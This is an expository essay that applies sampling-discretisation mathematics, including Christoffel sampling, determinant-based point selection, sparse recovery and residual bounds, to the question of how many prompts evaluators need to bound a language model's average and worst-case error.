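Random prompts are inefficient when K is large because most of them fall where functions in the subspace cannot peak sharply. Evaluators who know the subspace can sample more often where its functions can peak, which is where the *Christoffel function*, 1/F(x), is small. Its value at x is the smallest mean square of any function in the subspace that equals 1 at x. When that value is small, an error can be large at x and still small on average.

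*Christoffel sampling* gives each prompt its probability under μ multiplied by F(x)/N. These probabilities add up to 1 because F averages N. Evaluators then multiply the squared error on each sampled prompt by N/F(x), which corrects for the changed probabilities in the same way as importance weighting did for the hospitals. Dai and colleagues show that

m ≥ 3AN ln N / ε²

prompts are now enough for the same guarantee. The constant K has disappeared.

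The proof multiplies each function f(x) by √(N/F(x)). Under the new probabilities, the rescaled function has the same mean square as f has under μ. The squares of the rescaled basis functions add up to N on every prompt, so the rescaled subspace has K = 1, and the previous theorem applies.

If one of 20 combinations of language and phrasing has a mass of one in a million, Christoffel sampling still gives every combination a probability of 1/20, because F is the reciprocal of each combination's mass. About 72 of the 1,440 prompts then come from the rare combination, and each of them gets a small weight. This is ordinary stratified sampling, in which a researcher takes enough cases from every group. It reduces the number of prompts needed from 72 million to 1,440.

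The same effect occurs with polynomials, even without obvious groups of prompts. Suppose the error is a polynomial of degree at most 19 in prompt length, where length is uniformly distributed and rescaled to run from −1 to 1. These polynomials form a subspace with N = 20. F is N² = 400 at either end, so K is 20, and the theorem for random prompts requires about 29,000 of them. A polynomial in this subspace can have a root-mean-square norm of 0.05 and still reach 1 for the longest prompts. Dai and colleagues note that, for polynomials, equally weighted points can't determine the error over all prompts with fewer than order N² points, even if an expert chooses every one. Christoffel sampling needs only order N log N. In this example, it makes the longest and shortest prompts 20 times as likely as under uniform sampling, and medium-length prompts about 0.6 times as likely.

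*Optimal sampling for least-squares approximation* (Adcock, 2024) reviews these methods and shows that random sampling from the original distribution can be arbitrarily worse than Christoffel sampling. It also connects Christoffel sampling to several other methods, including optimal design of experiments in statistics and active learning in machine learning.

### Can evaluators carry this out?

Christoffel sampling requires a basis for the subspace, the distribution μ and a way to draw prompts with the new probabilities. *Optimal weighted least-squares methods* (2016) shows how to draw independent samples from the required distribution when the basis functions are known. But Dolbeault and Cohen (2020), in *Optimal sampling and Christoffel functions on general domains*, point out that this distribution depends on the subspace and μ, which can make sampling from it infeasible. They develop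 methods that use upper bounds for F instead.

Evaluators can avoid this difficulty for prompts by using a large pool of logged conversations. They can describe each logged prompt with N features and treat the pool as the whole population. F(x) divided by the number of prompts in the pool is then the *leverage score* of x, a standard statistical measure of how much one data point can influence a fitted model. Calculating leverage scores requires the prompts' features but not the model's answers, so the evaluators could calculate F for millions of prompts and score the model's answers to only 1,440 of them.

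The pool still has to contain the rare cases. If a combination accounts for one prompt in a million, a pool of 100,000 will probably contain no example of it, and then no choice of prompts from the pool can help. Applying the theorem for random prompts to the pool itself shows that 72 million logged prompts would be enough. This shifts most of the effort from scoring answers to collecting and classifying prompts, which is often easier. Evaluators who know the rare combination could also write prompts for it themselves.

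All of this depends on knowing the subspace in advance. If the subspace has no feature for grapefruit juice, F gives no reason to sample more questions about it. To guard against such a gap, an evaluator could draw 1,440 prompts from μ and another 1,440 by Christoffel sampling. With suitable weights, the combined sample behaves like one from a subspace with K at most 2, so it has the same guarantee as Christoffel sampling alone. The prompts drawn from μ also give the model's ordinary average error to within 0.036 with 95% confidence, whether or not the error lies in the subspace.

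### How few prompts could be enough?

Every method needs at least N prompts in general, because with fewer, some nonzero function in the subspace is zero at all of them. Random sampling needs about N ln N prompts. Limonova and Temlyakov (2020) showed in *On sampling discretization in L_2* that a carefully chosen set can avoid the extra factor of ln N.

Their proof relies on a theorem that Marcus, Spielman and Srivastava proved while solving the Kadison–Singer problem. The theorem shows that a large set of points can be split fairly. Suppose the population is two million equally likely prompts, with N = 20 and K = 1. The prompts can be divided into two groups so that, for every function in the subspace, each group contains between 49.55% and 50.45% of the total squared value. A random division would also be nearly fair at this stage, but the theorem still guarantees a nearly fair split when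 far fewer prompts remain.

Limonova and Temlyakov keep the smaller group, divide it again and repeat. Each division adds some distortion, and the distortion grows as the group shrinks. They stop when the number of prompts is of order KN. A later refinement, which Dai and colleagues describe, gives the following results for any ε between 0 and 1:

- with equal weights, order KN/ε² prompts are enough, although the sampled mean square can be as large as (1 + ε)K times the true one;
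- with suitable unequal weights, order N/ε² prompts keep it between 1 − ε and 1 + ε times the true one, whatever K is.

These are existence theorems with unspecified constants, so they don't tell an evaluator how many prompts to budget for. An older theorem by Batson, Spielman and Srivastava, which Limonova and Temlyakov restate, has explicit constants. For any N-dimensional subspace of real functions on a finite set of equally likely prompts, and any b > 1, some set of at most bN prompts (rounded up) has weights for which the weighted sum of squares lies between 1 and

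((√b + 1)/(√b − 1))²

times the true mean square. With N = 20 and b = 4, 80 prompts determine the mean square to within a factor of 9, and so the norm to within a factor of 3. With b = 13.93, 279 prompts determine the mean square to within a factor of 3. That is as precise as the random-sampling theorem with ε = 0.5, where the upper limit is also three times the lower one.

A random sample from μ still gives a valid estimate of average error if the subspace is wrong, but a list of 279 prompts selected for that subspace may not. The list is also easier for a model to memorise, particularly if evaluators reuse it.

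### Noisy answers and pass/fail scores

The theorems so far assume that evaluators can measure e(x) exactly. In the additive version of the medication example, 57 exact measurements would determine the error in every cell.

Those 57 prompts are nearly useless when the errors are measured from real answers. To predict the error for a new combination, evaluators would add the measurements for its drug, its language and its phrasing, then subtract twice the measurement for the reference prompt (one drug in plain English). If each measurement has variance σ², the prediction has variance (1 + 1 + 1 + 4)σ² = 7σ². When a model fails 5% of the time and the evaluators mark one answer to each prompt as right or wrong, σ is about 0.22 and the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.58, more than half the range of possible errors.

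A larger sample solves this by averaging out the noise. In *least-squares approximation*, evaluators choose the function in the subspace whose values are closest to the observed scores. If the sample satisfies the discretisation inequality and the noise on different prompts is independent, the expected mean square difference between the fitted function and the true error is at most

σ²N / ((1 − ε)m).

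The factor 1 − ε comes from the inequality for T, which prevents the fit from amplifying noise in any direction. For N = 57, K = 1 and ε = 0.5, a sample of about 5,300 random prompts satisfies the inequality with 95% probability. If σ = 0.22, the root-mean-square mistake due to noise is then at most about 0.03.

But this mistake does not shrink in proportion to the error, so noise removes much of the theorem's relative accuracy. Suppose the model fails on 1% of attempts at every prompt. With the same 5,300 prompts, the bound on the mistake is about 0.015, which is larger than the error itself. Reducing it to 0.001 would take about 1.1 million answers. Evaluators cannot avoid the problem by squaring the pass/fail scores and averaging them, because squaring 0 or 1 leaves it unchanged. A model with e(x) = 0.05 everywhere would therefore appear to have a root-mean-square error of √0.05, or about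 0.22.

If a model always gives the same answer to a prompt and a grader marks it pass or fail, then e(x) itself is always 0 or 1, and few such functions fit in a subspace. Suppose the error is additive, and the model passes on drug A but fails on drug B when the question is in plain English. The difference in error between the two drugs must then be the same in every language and phrasing. Because the error can only be 0 or 1, the model must always pass on drug A and always fail on drug B. Language and phrasing therefore have no effect for these two drugs, and by additivity they have none for any other drug. So a pass/fail error function can be additive only if it depends on at most one attribute.

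A similar restriction applies to every N-dimensional subspace. We can always find N prompts whose errors determine every function in the subspace, so the subspace contains at most 2ᴺ functions whose errors are all 0 or 1. For example, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns of passes and failures on 1,000 cells, and a 57-dimensional subspace contains at most 2⁵⁷ of them.

Expected scores are more flexible. A model might fail 2% of the time on an easy question in English, 5% if the question is in Spanish and 6% if it is also informally phrased. Effects like these can add up, at least approximately, but not always, because a probability must stay between 0 and 1. If one drug raises the failure rate by 60 percentage points and one language raises it by 50, the two together can't raise it by 110.

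*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) describes standard accuracy as the mean of item scores that are each 0 or 1. That mean gives a good estimate of average error, but a subspace assumption concerns the individual errors. Evaluators who want to use such an assumption can sample several answers to each prompt, or treat all the wordings of a question as one item and study its average failure rate. If they average over wordings, any guarantee covers only the average for each item, so the model could still fail on a particular wording.

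### Related methods in language model evaluation

No published evaluation of language models appears to use these theorems, but several recent methods rely on related ideas. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) uses the most similar mathematics. To choose training data, it represents each text as a vector and uses leverage scores to find texts unlike those already selected. It ranks candidates by leverage score instead of drawing them at random with known weights.

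Other researchers select small sets of test questions. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) does so without using any model's scores. It converts each prompt and its reference answer into a vector that represents their meaning, then looks for a subset that covers the whole collection well. In tests on 35 benchmarks and 18 models, this method outperformed twelve other selection methods. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) treats the questions as features for predicting a full benchmark score. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) applies a similar idea to whole benchmarks, using correlations among previously tested models to predict a new model's missing scores.

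Researchers assess these methods by how well they predict the scores of models that were not used to select the questions. Good predictions are evidence about models similar to those already tested, but a new model could have an unusual pattern of errors that the selected questions miss. The discretisation theorems, by contrast, cover every model whose error lies in the subspace, even if it is unlike earlier models.

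Active testing comes closer to Christoffel sampling, since it also chooses some prompts more often than others and can correct for this with weights. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to estimate a single model's average loss without bias. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) groups questions by how much a substitute model's answers vary in meaning, and uses the substitute to decide how many from each group to send to expert graders. It estimated average performance more accurately than uniform sampling with the same number of labels. Both methods adapt the sample to one model's average score, whereas Christoffel sampling adapts it to a subspace, so the same prompts can serve for any model whose error lies in that subspace.

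## What does it cost to bound the error on the worst prompt?

The root-mean-square norm can be small even when a model fails badly on a few prompts. Other norms give large errors more weight. For any p ≥ 1, the *Lp norm* of the error is

‖e‖ₚ = (average of |e(x)|^p under μ)^(1/p).

The root-mean-square norm is the case p = 2, and the maximum norm is the limit as p grows. For the earlier model that fails completely on one prompt in 400, the norm is 0.05 for p = 2, about 0.22 for p = 4 and 1 for the maximum norm.

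Hölder's inequality shows that the mean error on a slice of mass α is at most ‖e‖ₚ/α^(1/p). If the norm is 0.05, the mean error on a slice of mass 1% is at most 0.5 for p = 2, 0.16 for p = 4 and 0.05 for the maximum norm. A bound on a higher norm is therefore more useful, but it usually takes more prompts to prove.

### Norms between the root-mean-square and the maximum

For an error in an N-dimensional subspace, lowering p below 2 changes the number of prompts needed only a little. Dai, Kosov and Temlyakov (2022), in *Some improved bounds in sampling discretization of integral norms*, show that order KN log N well-chosen prompts are enough for p = 1, where K is the Nikol'skii constant. Their bound is slightly larger for p between 1 and 2.

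The number of prompts needed rises quickly as p increases above 2. Dai and colleagues prove in their survey that on the order of (KN)^(p/2) random prompts, times a squared logarithm, are enough to estimate the average of |f(x)|^p to within a fixed percentage for every f in the subspace. With N = 100 and K = 1, (KN)^(p/2) is 100 for p = 2, 10,000 for p = 4 and a million for p = 6, before constants and logarithms.

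No general theorem can reduce the power p/2. The survey's counterexample uses the Rademacher functions, which behave like independent coin tosses with values +1 and −1. For prompts, we can use 100 independent yes-or-no features, each present half the time and coded as +1 or −1. The subspace consists of all weighted sums of these codes, so N = 100 and K = 1.

Pick any prompt in the sample and give each feature a weight equal to its code on that prompt. The resulting function f is 100 there, because every term is 1. On most other prompts the terms largely cancel, and the average of f⁴ is only 3 × 100² − 2 × 100 = 29,800. But in a sample of m prompts, the chosen prompt alone adds 100⁴/m to the sampled average. If that average may be at most 1.5 times the true one, then

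m ≥ 100⁴ / (1.5 × 29,800) ≈ 2,237.

For p = 2, the same argument shows only that at least 67 prompts are needed. Weighting the prompts unequally doesn't avoid the problem. A similar calculation shows that at least 1,119 prompts are still needed if the weighted average must also be at least half the true average.

In this example, too small a sample makes the norm look too large, which is harmless if evaluators only want an upper limit. For weighted sums of these codes, the average of f⁴ is at most three times the square of the average of f², so a good estimate of the root-mean-square norm gives an upper limit on the L4 norm. Evaluators need the 2,237 prompts to estimate the norm accurately.

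### Twenty prompts and a factor of 20

For the maximum norm, evaluators want a list of prompts and a factor C such that, for every function in the subspace, the largest error on any prompt is at most C times the largest error on the list. If N = 20 and the evaluators can measure errors exactly, 20 well-chosen prompts give C = 20. Dai and colleagues include the proof, which uses determinants, in their survey.

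1. For any 20 prompts, put the values of 20 basis functions into a 20 × 20 table and calculate its determinant. Choose the prompts that make its absolute value as large as possible. (A model accepts prompts only up to some length, so there are finitely many to choose from.)
2. For each chosen prompt xⱼ, let Lⱼ(x) be the determinant after replacing xⱼ with x, divided by the original determinant. As a function of x, Lⱼ lies in the subspace. It equals 1 at xⱼ and 0 at the other chosen prompts, and its absolute value never exceeds 1, because no replacement can increase the determinant.
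3. Every function in the subspace is therefore f(x) = f(x₁)L₁(x) + … + f(x₂₀)L₂₀(x), which gives

|f(x)| ≤ |f(x₁)| + … + |f(x₂₀)|.

The error on any prompt is at most the sum of the 20 observed errors. If the largest observed error is 0.01, no prompt has an error above 0.2. If the other 19 are 0, no prompt has an error above 0.01.

For particular subspaces, the error bound can be much tighter than the one the general factor gives. In the additive medication example, with N = 57, the error in any cell is at most the sum of three measured errors, because the term subtracted from that sum can't be negative. If none of the 57 measured errors exceeds 0.01, no cell has an error above 0.03, whereas the general theorem gives a bound of 0.57.

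The proof requires only that no single replacement increases the determinant, so evaluators don't have to search all of the roughly 4 × 10¹⁰¹ sets of 20 prompts in a pool of a million. They can start with any 20 prompts whose determinant is not zero and keep making replacements that increase it. In each round, they check about 20 million replacements, using the basis functions but not the model's answers. If they stop when no replacement increases the determinant by more than 10%, the factor is 22 instead of 20.

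But the guarantee covers only the searched prompts. If a prompt outside the pool would triple the determinant, the corresponding Lⱼ is 3 at that prompt, and the error there can exceed the bound. A guarantee for all prompts requires a search over every possible prompt or a proof that makes the search unnecessary.

### What more prompts buy

A few hundred prompts can reduce the factor from N to order √N. One way is to bound the root-mean-square norm, then use the Nikol'skii inequality to bound the uniform norm by multiplying by √(KN). *A survey on sampling recovery* (2026) describes this method as well known, and *Sampling discretization of the uniform norm* (Kashin, Konyagin and Temlyakov, 2021) uses it to show that order N points give a factor proportional to √(KN).

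A large K makes this route less practical. In the example with four languages of very unequal frequency, KN was 500. But the maximum norm doesn't depend on μ, so evaluators can draw the prompts from any distribution. A lemma of Kiefer and Wolfowitz shows that for every subspace, some distribution has K = 1. In the medication example, that distribution gives all 20 combinations the same probability, as Christoffel sampling did.

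Suppose evaluators draw 960 prompts from this distribution. By the matrix inequality from the previous section, the true mean square is at most twice the sampled one, with 95% probability. This takes fewer prompts than before because it uses only the lower half of the inequality. The maximum is then at most √(2 × 20) ≈ 6.3 times the sampled root-mean-square error. If the largest observed error is 0.01, no prompt has an error above 0.063. If the sampled root-mean-square error is 0.003, the limit falls to 0.019. If the evaluators had drawn prompts from the original μ with KN = 500, they would have needed about 24,000 of them, and the factor would have been 31.6.

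Choosing prompts carefully, rather than at random, removes the logarithm from the number needed. Dai and colleagues prove that on the order of N/ε² chosen prompts give a factor of (1 + ε)√N, but they don't specify the constant in the number of prompts. The theorem of Batson, Spielman and Srivastava provides explicit numbers. It gave 80 weighted prompts whose weighted sum of squares lies between 1 and 9 times the mean square. If the subspace contains the constant functions, the weights add up to at most 9, so the factor is at most √9 × √20 ≈ 13.4. With 500 prompts, this bound falls to 6.7.

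Bounding the error to within a factor of 2 requires far more prompts. The proof uses a *net*, a finite list of functions such that every possible error function is close to one on the list.

1. Consider all functions in the subspace with a maximum norm of at most 1. Choose as many of them as possible such that any two differ by more than 1/4 on some prompt. Every other function in the set is then within 1/4 of a chosen one on all prompts.
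2. Balls of radius 1/8 around the chosen functions do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 9/8. In 20 dimensions, volume grows as the 20th power of the radius, so there are at most 9²⁰ chosen functions.
3. For each chosen function g, test a prompt where |g| is largest.
4. If f has a maximum norm of 1, some chosen g is within 1/4 of it everywhere. The maximum of |g| is at least 3/4, so |f| is at least 1/2 on the prompt for g.

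This takes up to 9²⁰, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹, prompts. A referee of the survey pointed out that 5ᴺ are enough, which is about 9.5 × 10¹³ for N = 20. This better bound comes from covering the prompts instead of the functions. Evaluators test enough prompts that each untested prompt is close to a tested one, meaning that no function with a maximum norm of 1 differs by more than 1/2 between the two. Testing 5²⁰ prompts at a million a day would still take about 261,000 years.

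Factors between √N and 2 are also possible. Products of 20 functions from the subspace span a space of at most 69 billion dimensions. If f lies in the subspace, its 20th power lies in this larger space. Applying the determinant argument there and taking the 20th root gives a factor of 3.5.

The table lists results for a general 20-dimensional subspace when the largest observed error is 0.01. The rows for weighted prompts assume the subspace contains the constant functions.

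| How evaluators choose the prompts | Number of prompts | Factor | Limit on the worst error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest determinant | 20 | 20 | 0.20 |
| Weighted prompts | 80 | 13.4 | 0.13 |
| Weighted prompts | 500 | 6.7 | 0.067 |
| At random with K = 1 (95% probability) | 960 | 6.3 | 0.063 |
| At random with K = 1 (95% probability) | 24,000 | 4.7 | 0.047 |
| Largest determinant for products of 20 functions | 6.9 × 10¹⁰ | 3.5 | 0.035 |
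| Covering the prompts | 9.5 × 10¹³ | 2 | 0.02 |
| Covering the functions | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 2 | 0.02 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first thousand prompts.

### Why the growth is exponential

A cleverer proof could lower some of these numbers, but no proof can avoid exponential growth for every subspace. The standard counterexample is a *lacunary* trigonometric sum, a sum of waves whose frequencies grow at least geometrically, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. For these subspaces, Kashin and colleagues restate an earlier theorem that a factor of C requires at least

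(N/e) · exp(cN/C²)

points, where c is a positive constant that depends only on how fast the frequencies grow. If C is fixed, this grows exponentially with N. If C is √N, it is only of order N, which agrees with the results above. In between, even N¹⁰ points leave a factor of at least order √(N/log N) in the worst case.

Kashin and colleagues also give a short proof of a similar bound, using random signs. The proof is easiest to follow with yes-or-no features in place of waves. Suppose there are 200 features, again coded as +1 or −1, and every combination is possible. Give each feature a random sign, and let f(x) be the average of sign times code. Then f always equals 1 on the prompt whose codes match all the signs. But for any prompt fixed before the signs are drawn, the probability that |f| reaches 1/2 is at most 2e⁻²⁵, by Hoeffding's inequality. By the union bound, for any list of up to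 36 billion prompts, some choice of signs keeps |f| below 1/2 on the whole list. So no list of that size can guarantee that the maximum of |f| over all prompts is at most twice its maximum on the list.

For 20 features, a direct count of the same kind rules out only lists of 24 prompts or fewer. The number of prompts needed could be anywhere from 25 to 9.5 × 10¹³, so the exponential lower bound is of little use for subspaces as small as N = 20.

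Unlike f, a failure rate can't be negative. So if a failure rate is a constant plus a weighted sum of the codes, its maximum is at most twice its average when each feature is present half the time. A low average therefore rules out a high maximum. If pairs of features can also have effects, a failure rate can be low on every listed prompt and still high on another. For example, the square of f is never negative, and it reaches 1 on some prompt while staying below 1/4 on all 36 billion listed ones. It lies in a subspace with N = 19,901, made up of a constant and one effect for each pair.

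### Subspaces where the maximum is cheap

Some subspaces need far fewer prompts because multiplying their functions together adds few new dimensions. Suppose again that the error is a polynomial of degree at most 19 in prompt length, so N = 20. The product of eight such polynomials has degree at most 152, so it lies in a space of only 153 dimensions. By the determinant argument, 153 well-chosen lengths bound the maximum error to within a factor of 153^(1/8), or about 1.9. For a general 20-dimensional subspace, products of eight functions can span a space of 2.2 million dimensions.

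Polynomials of degree at most 3 in three numerical attributes also have N = 20, and the same method guarantees a factor of 2 for them with about 14,000 prompts. More generally, Dai and colleagues show that N(log N)^d points are enough for a constant factor for polynomials of degree at least d² in d ≥ 2 variables.

Sums of waves can be just as easy if the frequencies are consecutive. With all frequencies up to 10, the subspace has 21 dimensions, and 41 evenly spaced points bound the maximum to within a factor of 1.4. By a lemma of Marcel Riesz, such a function can't fall away from its peak faster than a cosine of frequency 10, so it still has most of its peak height at the nearest point. With frequencies of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2²⁰, a peak can be so narrow that 41 points all miss it.

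Dimension alone therefore doesn't determine how many prompts are needed. Kashin and colleagues prove that subspaces built from randomly chosen frequencies are also hard with high probability. Their upper bound depends on how well simpler functions can approximate a kernel associated with the subspace, and they say that finding convenient properties for estimating this is an important open problem. An evaluator whose subspace is built from arbitrary features of prompts might have to assume the general case.

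### From the average error to the worst one

All these factors apply to exact measurements, whereas evaluators usually see only passes and failures. For failure rates, the Nikol'skii inequality gives a simpler route that works with such data. The mean square of e is at most its maximum times its average, because e(x)² ≤ ‖e‖∞ · e(x) when e is never negative. Substituting this into ‖e‖∞² ≤ KN‖e‖₂² and dividing by ‖e‖∞ gives

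worst error ≤ KN × average error.

If KN = 20 and the average error is 1%, the error on any prompt is at most 20%. A model reaches this limit if it fails 20% of the time on one of 20 equally common combinations and never on the others.

Evaluators can estimate the average from ordinary random prompts, with one answer to each. By the rule of three, n passes in a row limit the average failure rate to about 3/n with 95% confidence, so they limit the failure rate on the *worst* prompt to about

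3KN/n.

If KN = 20, then 6,000 passes in a row show that the model fails at most 1% of the time on any prompt. With the four unequal languages and KN = 500, the same 6,000 passes would show only that it fails at most 25% of the time. Drawing the 20 combinations equally often would lower the limit to 1% again, because K would then be 1.

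## What if the assumed subspace is unknown or only roughly right?

The guarantees for subspaces require evaluators to write down N functions, and the model's error must be a weighted sum of them. Evaluators may have several candidate sets of functions and no way to choose between them. One evaluator might think the error is additive in drug, language and phrasing, and another that it depends on the length of the prompt.

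If the evaluators have a short list of candidate subspaces, one random sample of prompts can cover them all. For the additive subspace, with N = 57 and K = 1, about 5,300 random prompts keep the sampled mean square within 50% of the true one with 95% probability. The chance of failure falls exponentially as the sample grows, so by the union bound about 6,900 prompts are enough for ten such subspaces at once, and about 10,000 for a thousand. The bound on the error's norm holds if any candidate contains the error, and the evaluators don't need to know which one. Mathematicians call using the same sample for several subspaces *universal discretisation*, and Dai and colleagues prove a general version for any finite collection of subspaces whose functions can't peak too sharply.

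### Choosing a few functions from a long list

In the earlier example, prompts have 40 independent yes-or-no features, each present half the time and coded as +1 or −1. The 821-dimensional subspace of single features and pairs excludes any failure that needs three features at once. Adding all products of three different codes gives a list of 10,701 functions, called a *dictionary*. A function is *s-sparse* if it is a weighted sum of at most s functions from the dictionary. The failure "features 1, 2 and 3 are all present" is 8-sparse because its indicator, (1 + a)(1 + b)(1 + c)/8, where a, b and c are the three codes, expands into a weighted sum of eight dictionary functions.

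There are about 4 × 10²⁷ ways to choose eight functions from this dictionary, and each choice spans its own subspace. The union bound still works because the number of prompts it requires grows only logarithmically with the number of subspaces. The table gives the number of random prompts needed to keep the sampled mean square within 50% of the true one, with 95% probability.

| What evaluators assume about the error | Prompts |
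|---|---|
| A sum of eight known functions | 550 |
| A sum of any eight of the 10,701 functions | 6,700 |
| A sum of any eight of 760,099 functions (products of up to five features) | 9,900 |
| Any sum of the 10,701 functions | 1.7 million |

Not knowing which eight functions matter costs a factor of 12. Allowing all of them to matter costs a factor of about 3,000.

For larger s the union bound becomes wasteful, since it grows roughly like s² ln N. The survey by Dai and colleagues includes a sharper theorem with two conditions. No function in the dictionary may exceed 1 in absolute value on any prompt. There must also be a constant B such that, for every sum of s functions from the dictionary, the squared coefficients add up to at most B times the sum's mean square. (The survey calls this constant K, but it is different from the Nikol'skii constant.) If evaluators then draw

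m ≥ C · B · s · ln N · (ln 2Bs)² · (ln 2Bs + ln ln N)

prompts independently from μ, the sampled mean square is within a fraction ε of the true one for all s-sparse functions at once, with high probability. Here ε must be below 1/2. Apart from logarithms of s, the number of prompts grows in proportion to s, and it grows only a little faster than the logarithm of N.

The survey does not specify C, which depends on ε. For s = 8, B = 1 and N = 10,701, the formula gives about 2,900 times C, so an evaluator could plan only with the union bound's figure of 6,700.

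In the example B is 1, because the products are orthogonal and each has a mean square of 1. Near-duplicates in the dictionary make B large. Suppose two features agree on 99% of prompts. The difference between their codes is ±2 on the other 1% and zero elsewhere, so its mean square is 0.04. Its squared coefficients add up to 2, so B is at least 2/0.04 = 50. An evaluator who adds every feature anyone can think of will probably include many such pairs, and the theorem's number of prompts rises at least in proportion to B.

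Sparsity doesn't remove the difficulty of bounding rare failures either. Together, the two conditions imply that an s-sparse function's maximum norm is at most √(Bs) times its root-mean-square norm. By the same argument as before, the class can contain the indicator of a failure with mass q only if Bs is at least 1/q. For example, a failure that needs ten features at once affects one prompt in 1,024, and writing its indicator takes 1,024 products.

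### Reconstructing the error

A bound on the norm limits the overall size of the error but does not identify the inputs where it occurs. If a model fails exactly when three particular features are present, its error has a root-mean-square norm of 0.35. Someone who wants to fix the model or warn its users needs to know which three features.

*Sampling recovery* means reconstructing a whole function from its values at finitely many points. A universal sample contains enough information to do this if the measurements are exact. Suppose two 8-sparse functions have the same values on every sampled prompt. Their difference is 16-sparse and zero on the sample. If the discretisation inequality holds for all 16-sparse functions, which takes about 24,000 random prompts by the union bound, then the difference has a true mean square of zero, so the two functions are the same. Therefore only one 8-sparse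 error function fits the measurements, and it gives the error on every prompt.

This is the idea behind *compressed sensing*, the field that reconstructs signals with few nonzero coefficients from a small number of measurements. Its central condition is the *restricted isometry property*. To state it for prompts, put the values of the dictionary functions in a table with one row for each of the m sampled prompts and one column for each function, and divide every entry by √m. The table has the property of order s if, for any list of coefficients with at most s nonzero entries, multiplying the table by the list gives a result whose sum of squares is within a fixed percentage of the list's own. When the dictionary is orthonormal, the squared coefficients add up to the function's mean square, so the property is the same as the discretisation inequality for s-sparse functions. Dai and colleagues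 state this equivalence as a theorem. Results from one field can therefore be used in the other. *A survey on sampling recovery* reports that, for sums of waves, known results on restricted isometry remove one logarithmic factor from the number of points.

Finding the right eight functions by trying all 4 × 10²⁷ choices is impossible. A practical alternative is *orthogonal matching pursuit*:

1. Find the dictionary function that correlates most strongly with the errors on the sampled prompts, and select it.
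2. Fit all the selected functions to the sampled errors by least squares.
3. Subtract the fit, and repeat the search on what remains.

Each round compares at most 10,701 functions. According to *A survey on sampling recovery*, a constant times s rounds are enough to bring the error within a constant factor of the error of the best possible s-sparse approximation, provided the dictionary is bounded and nearly orthogonal and the sample is universal for somewhat more than s terms. The survey doesn't give a value for either constant.

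### When the error is only close to the subspace

No real error function will be exactly additive or exactly sparse. Write e = g + r, where g lies in the assumed subspace and the *residual* r is whatever is left over. Let ‖f‖_S be the root-mean-square value of a function f over the sampled prompts, and suppose that the discretisation inequality holds on the subspace, so that ‖g‖₂ ≤ c‖g‖_S with c = 1/√(1 − ε). By the triangle inequality, the norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms, so

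‖e‖₂ ≤ ‖g‖₂ + ‖r‖₂ ≤ c‖g‖_S + ‖r‖₂.

Since g = e − r, the triangle inequality also gives ‖g‖_S ≤ ‖e‖_S + ‖r‖_S. Therefore

‖e‖₂ ≤ c‖e‖_S + c‖r‖_S + ‖r‖₂.

Neither norm of r can exceed its largest absolute value, and so

‖e‖₂ ≤ c‖e‖_S + (1 + c) · max|r|.

This argument slightly modifies one in *A survey on sampling recovery*, which uses the same steps to bound the error of a least-squares fit.

Even a small residual can loosen the bound considerably. In an earlier example, 1,600 prompts with N = 20, K = 1 and ε = 0.5 had a sampled norm of 0.01, which limited the true norm to 0.0142. If the residual can be as large as 0.02 on some prompt, the limit rises to 0.062, and more than three quarters of the new limit comes from the residual. For a slice of mass 1%, the guaranteed limit on the mean error rises from 0.14 to 0.62.

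The bound can also be vacuous. Suppose the residual is 1 on a set of prompts with mass one in a million and 0 everywhere else. Then (1 + c) · max|r| is 2.41, although no error exceeds 1. The residual's root-mean-square norm is only 0.001.

The second-to-last line of the derivation gives a tighter bound in this case. A random sample of 1,600 prompts has a 99.8% chance of missing the spike, and if it does, ‖r‖_S is 0 and the spike adds only 0.001 to the bound. *A survey on sampling recovery* lists a similar refinement among the important recent steps in the field. That refinement measures the distance from the subspace by an average, half over μ and half over the sampled points, which a narrow spike barely affects.

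There is no such refinement for the worst prompt, because the spike is the worst error. The survey's theorem on least squares in the maximum norm limits the mistake in the fitted error on any prompt to (1 + 2c√(KN)) · max|r|. With N = 20 and K = 1, the factor is 13.6. If the residual never exceeds 0.02, the fitted error is wrong by at most 0.27 on any prompt, but with the spike the bound is uninformative.

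### Can evaluators measure the residual?

Part of the misfit between the error e and the assumed subspace can be measured. Let h be a function fitted to one sample. Because h lies in the subspace, e − h is a valid residual, and new prompts drawn from μ give an unbiased estimate of its mean square.

Checking the assumption on held-out prompts works well when it fails over a large part of the distribution. Suppose an evaluator assumes that language and phrasing have additive effects, but informally phrased Spanish questions, one of 20 equally common combinations, have a failure rate 20 percentage points higher than additive effects would predict. A least-squares fit to the whole distribution would spread the discrepancy over all the combinations. Its root-mean-square residual would be 0.035, and it would underestimate the error for informal Spanish by 12 points. About one held-out prompt in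 20 would come from that combination, so a moderately large held-out set would show the problem.

Testing on held-out prompts does not bound the maximum of the residual. If |e − h| is at most 0.02 on all of 1,600 held-out prompts, the rule of three shows, with 95% confidence, that it exceeds 0.02 on at most about 0.19% of the distribution, but not by how much. If |e − h| never exceeds 1, the mean square of the residual is at most 0.0004 + 0.0019 = 0.0023, and its norm is at most 0.048.

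An evaluator could reach nearly the same conclusion without assuming a subspace. If the errors themselves were at most 0.02 on 1,600 random prompts, the same calculation would limit the norm of e to 0.048. The much tighter limit of 0.0142 depends on a belief, held on grounds other than the data used to check the subspace, that the error has no narrow spikes. Held-out prompts can refute a bad subspace, but they can't confirm a good one precisely enough to justify the tighter limit.

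### Noisy answers

In practice, evaluators see only single answers, each with an error of 0 or 1, and can't observe the error rate e(x) directly. Squaring 0 or 1 leaves it unchanged, so the squared errors average to e(x) instead of e(x)². This average is too high by e(x)(1 − e(x)), the variance of a single answer's error.

Suppose a model fails 0%, 10%, 10% and 40% of the time on four equally common prompts. The true mean square of the error is (0 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.16)/4 = 0.045, which gives a norm of 0.21. The squares of single observed errors, each 0 or 1, average (0 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4)/4 = 0.15, which gives a norm of 0.39. Sampling more prompts would make this overestimate more precise without correcting it.

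Asking each prompt twice and multiplying the two observed errors, as described earlier, removes this bias. For the four prompts, the products average 0.045, as they should. The same correction works for the residual, because if y₁ and y₂ are the two observed errors, (y₁ − h)(y₂ − h) averages (e − h)².

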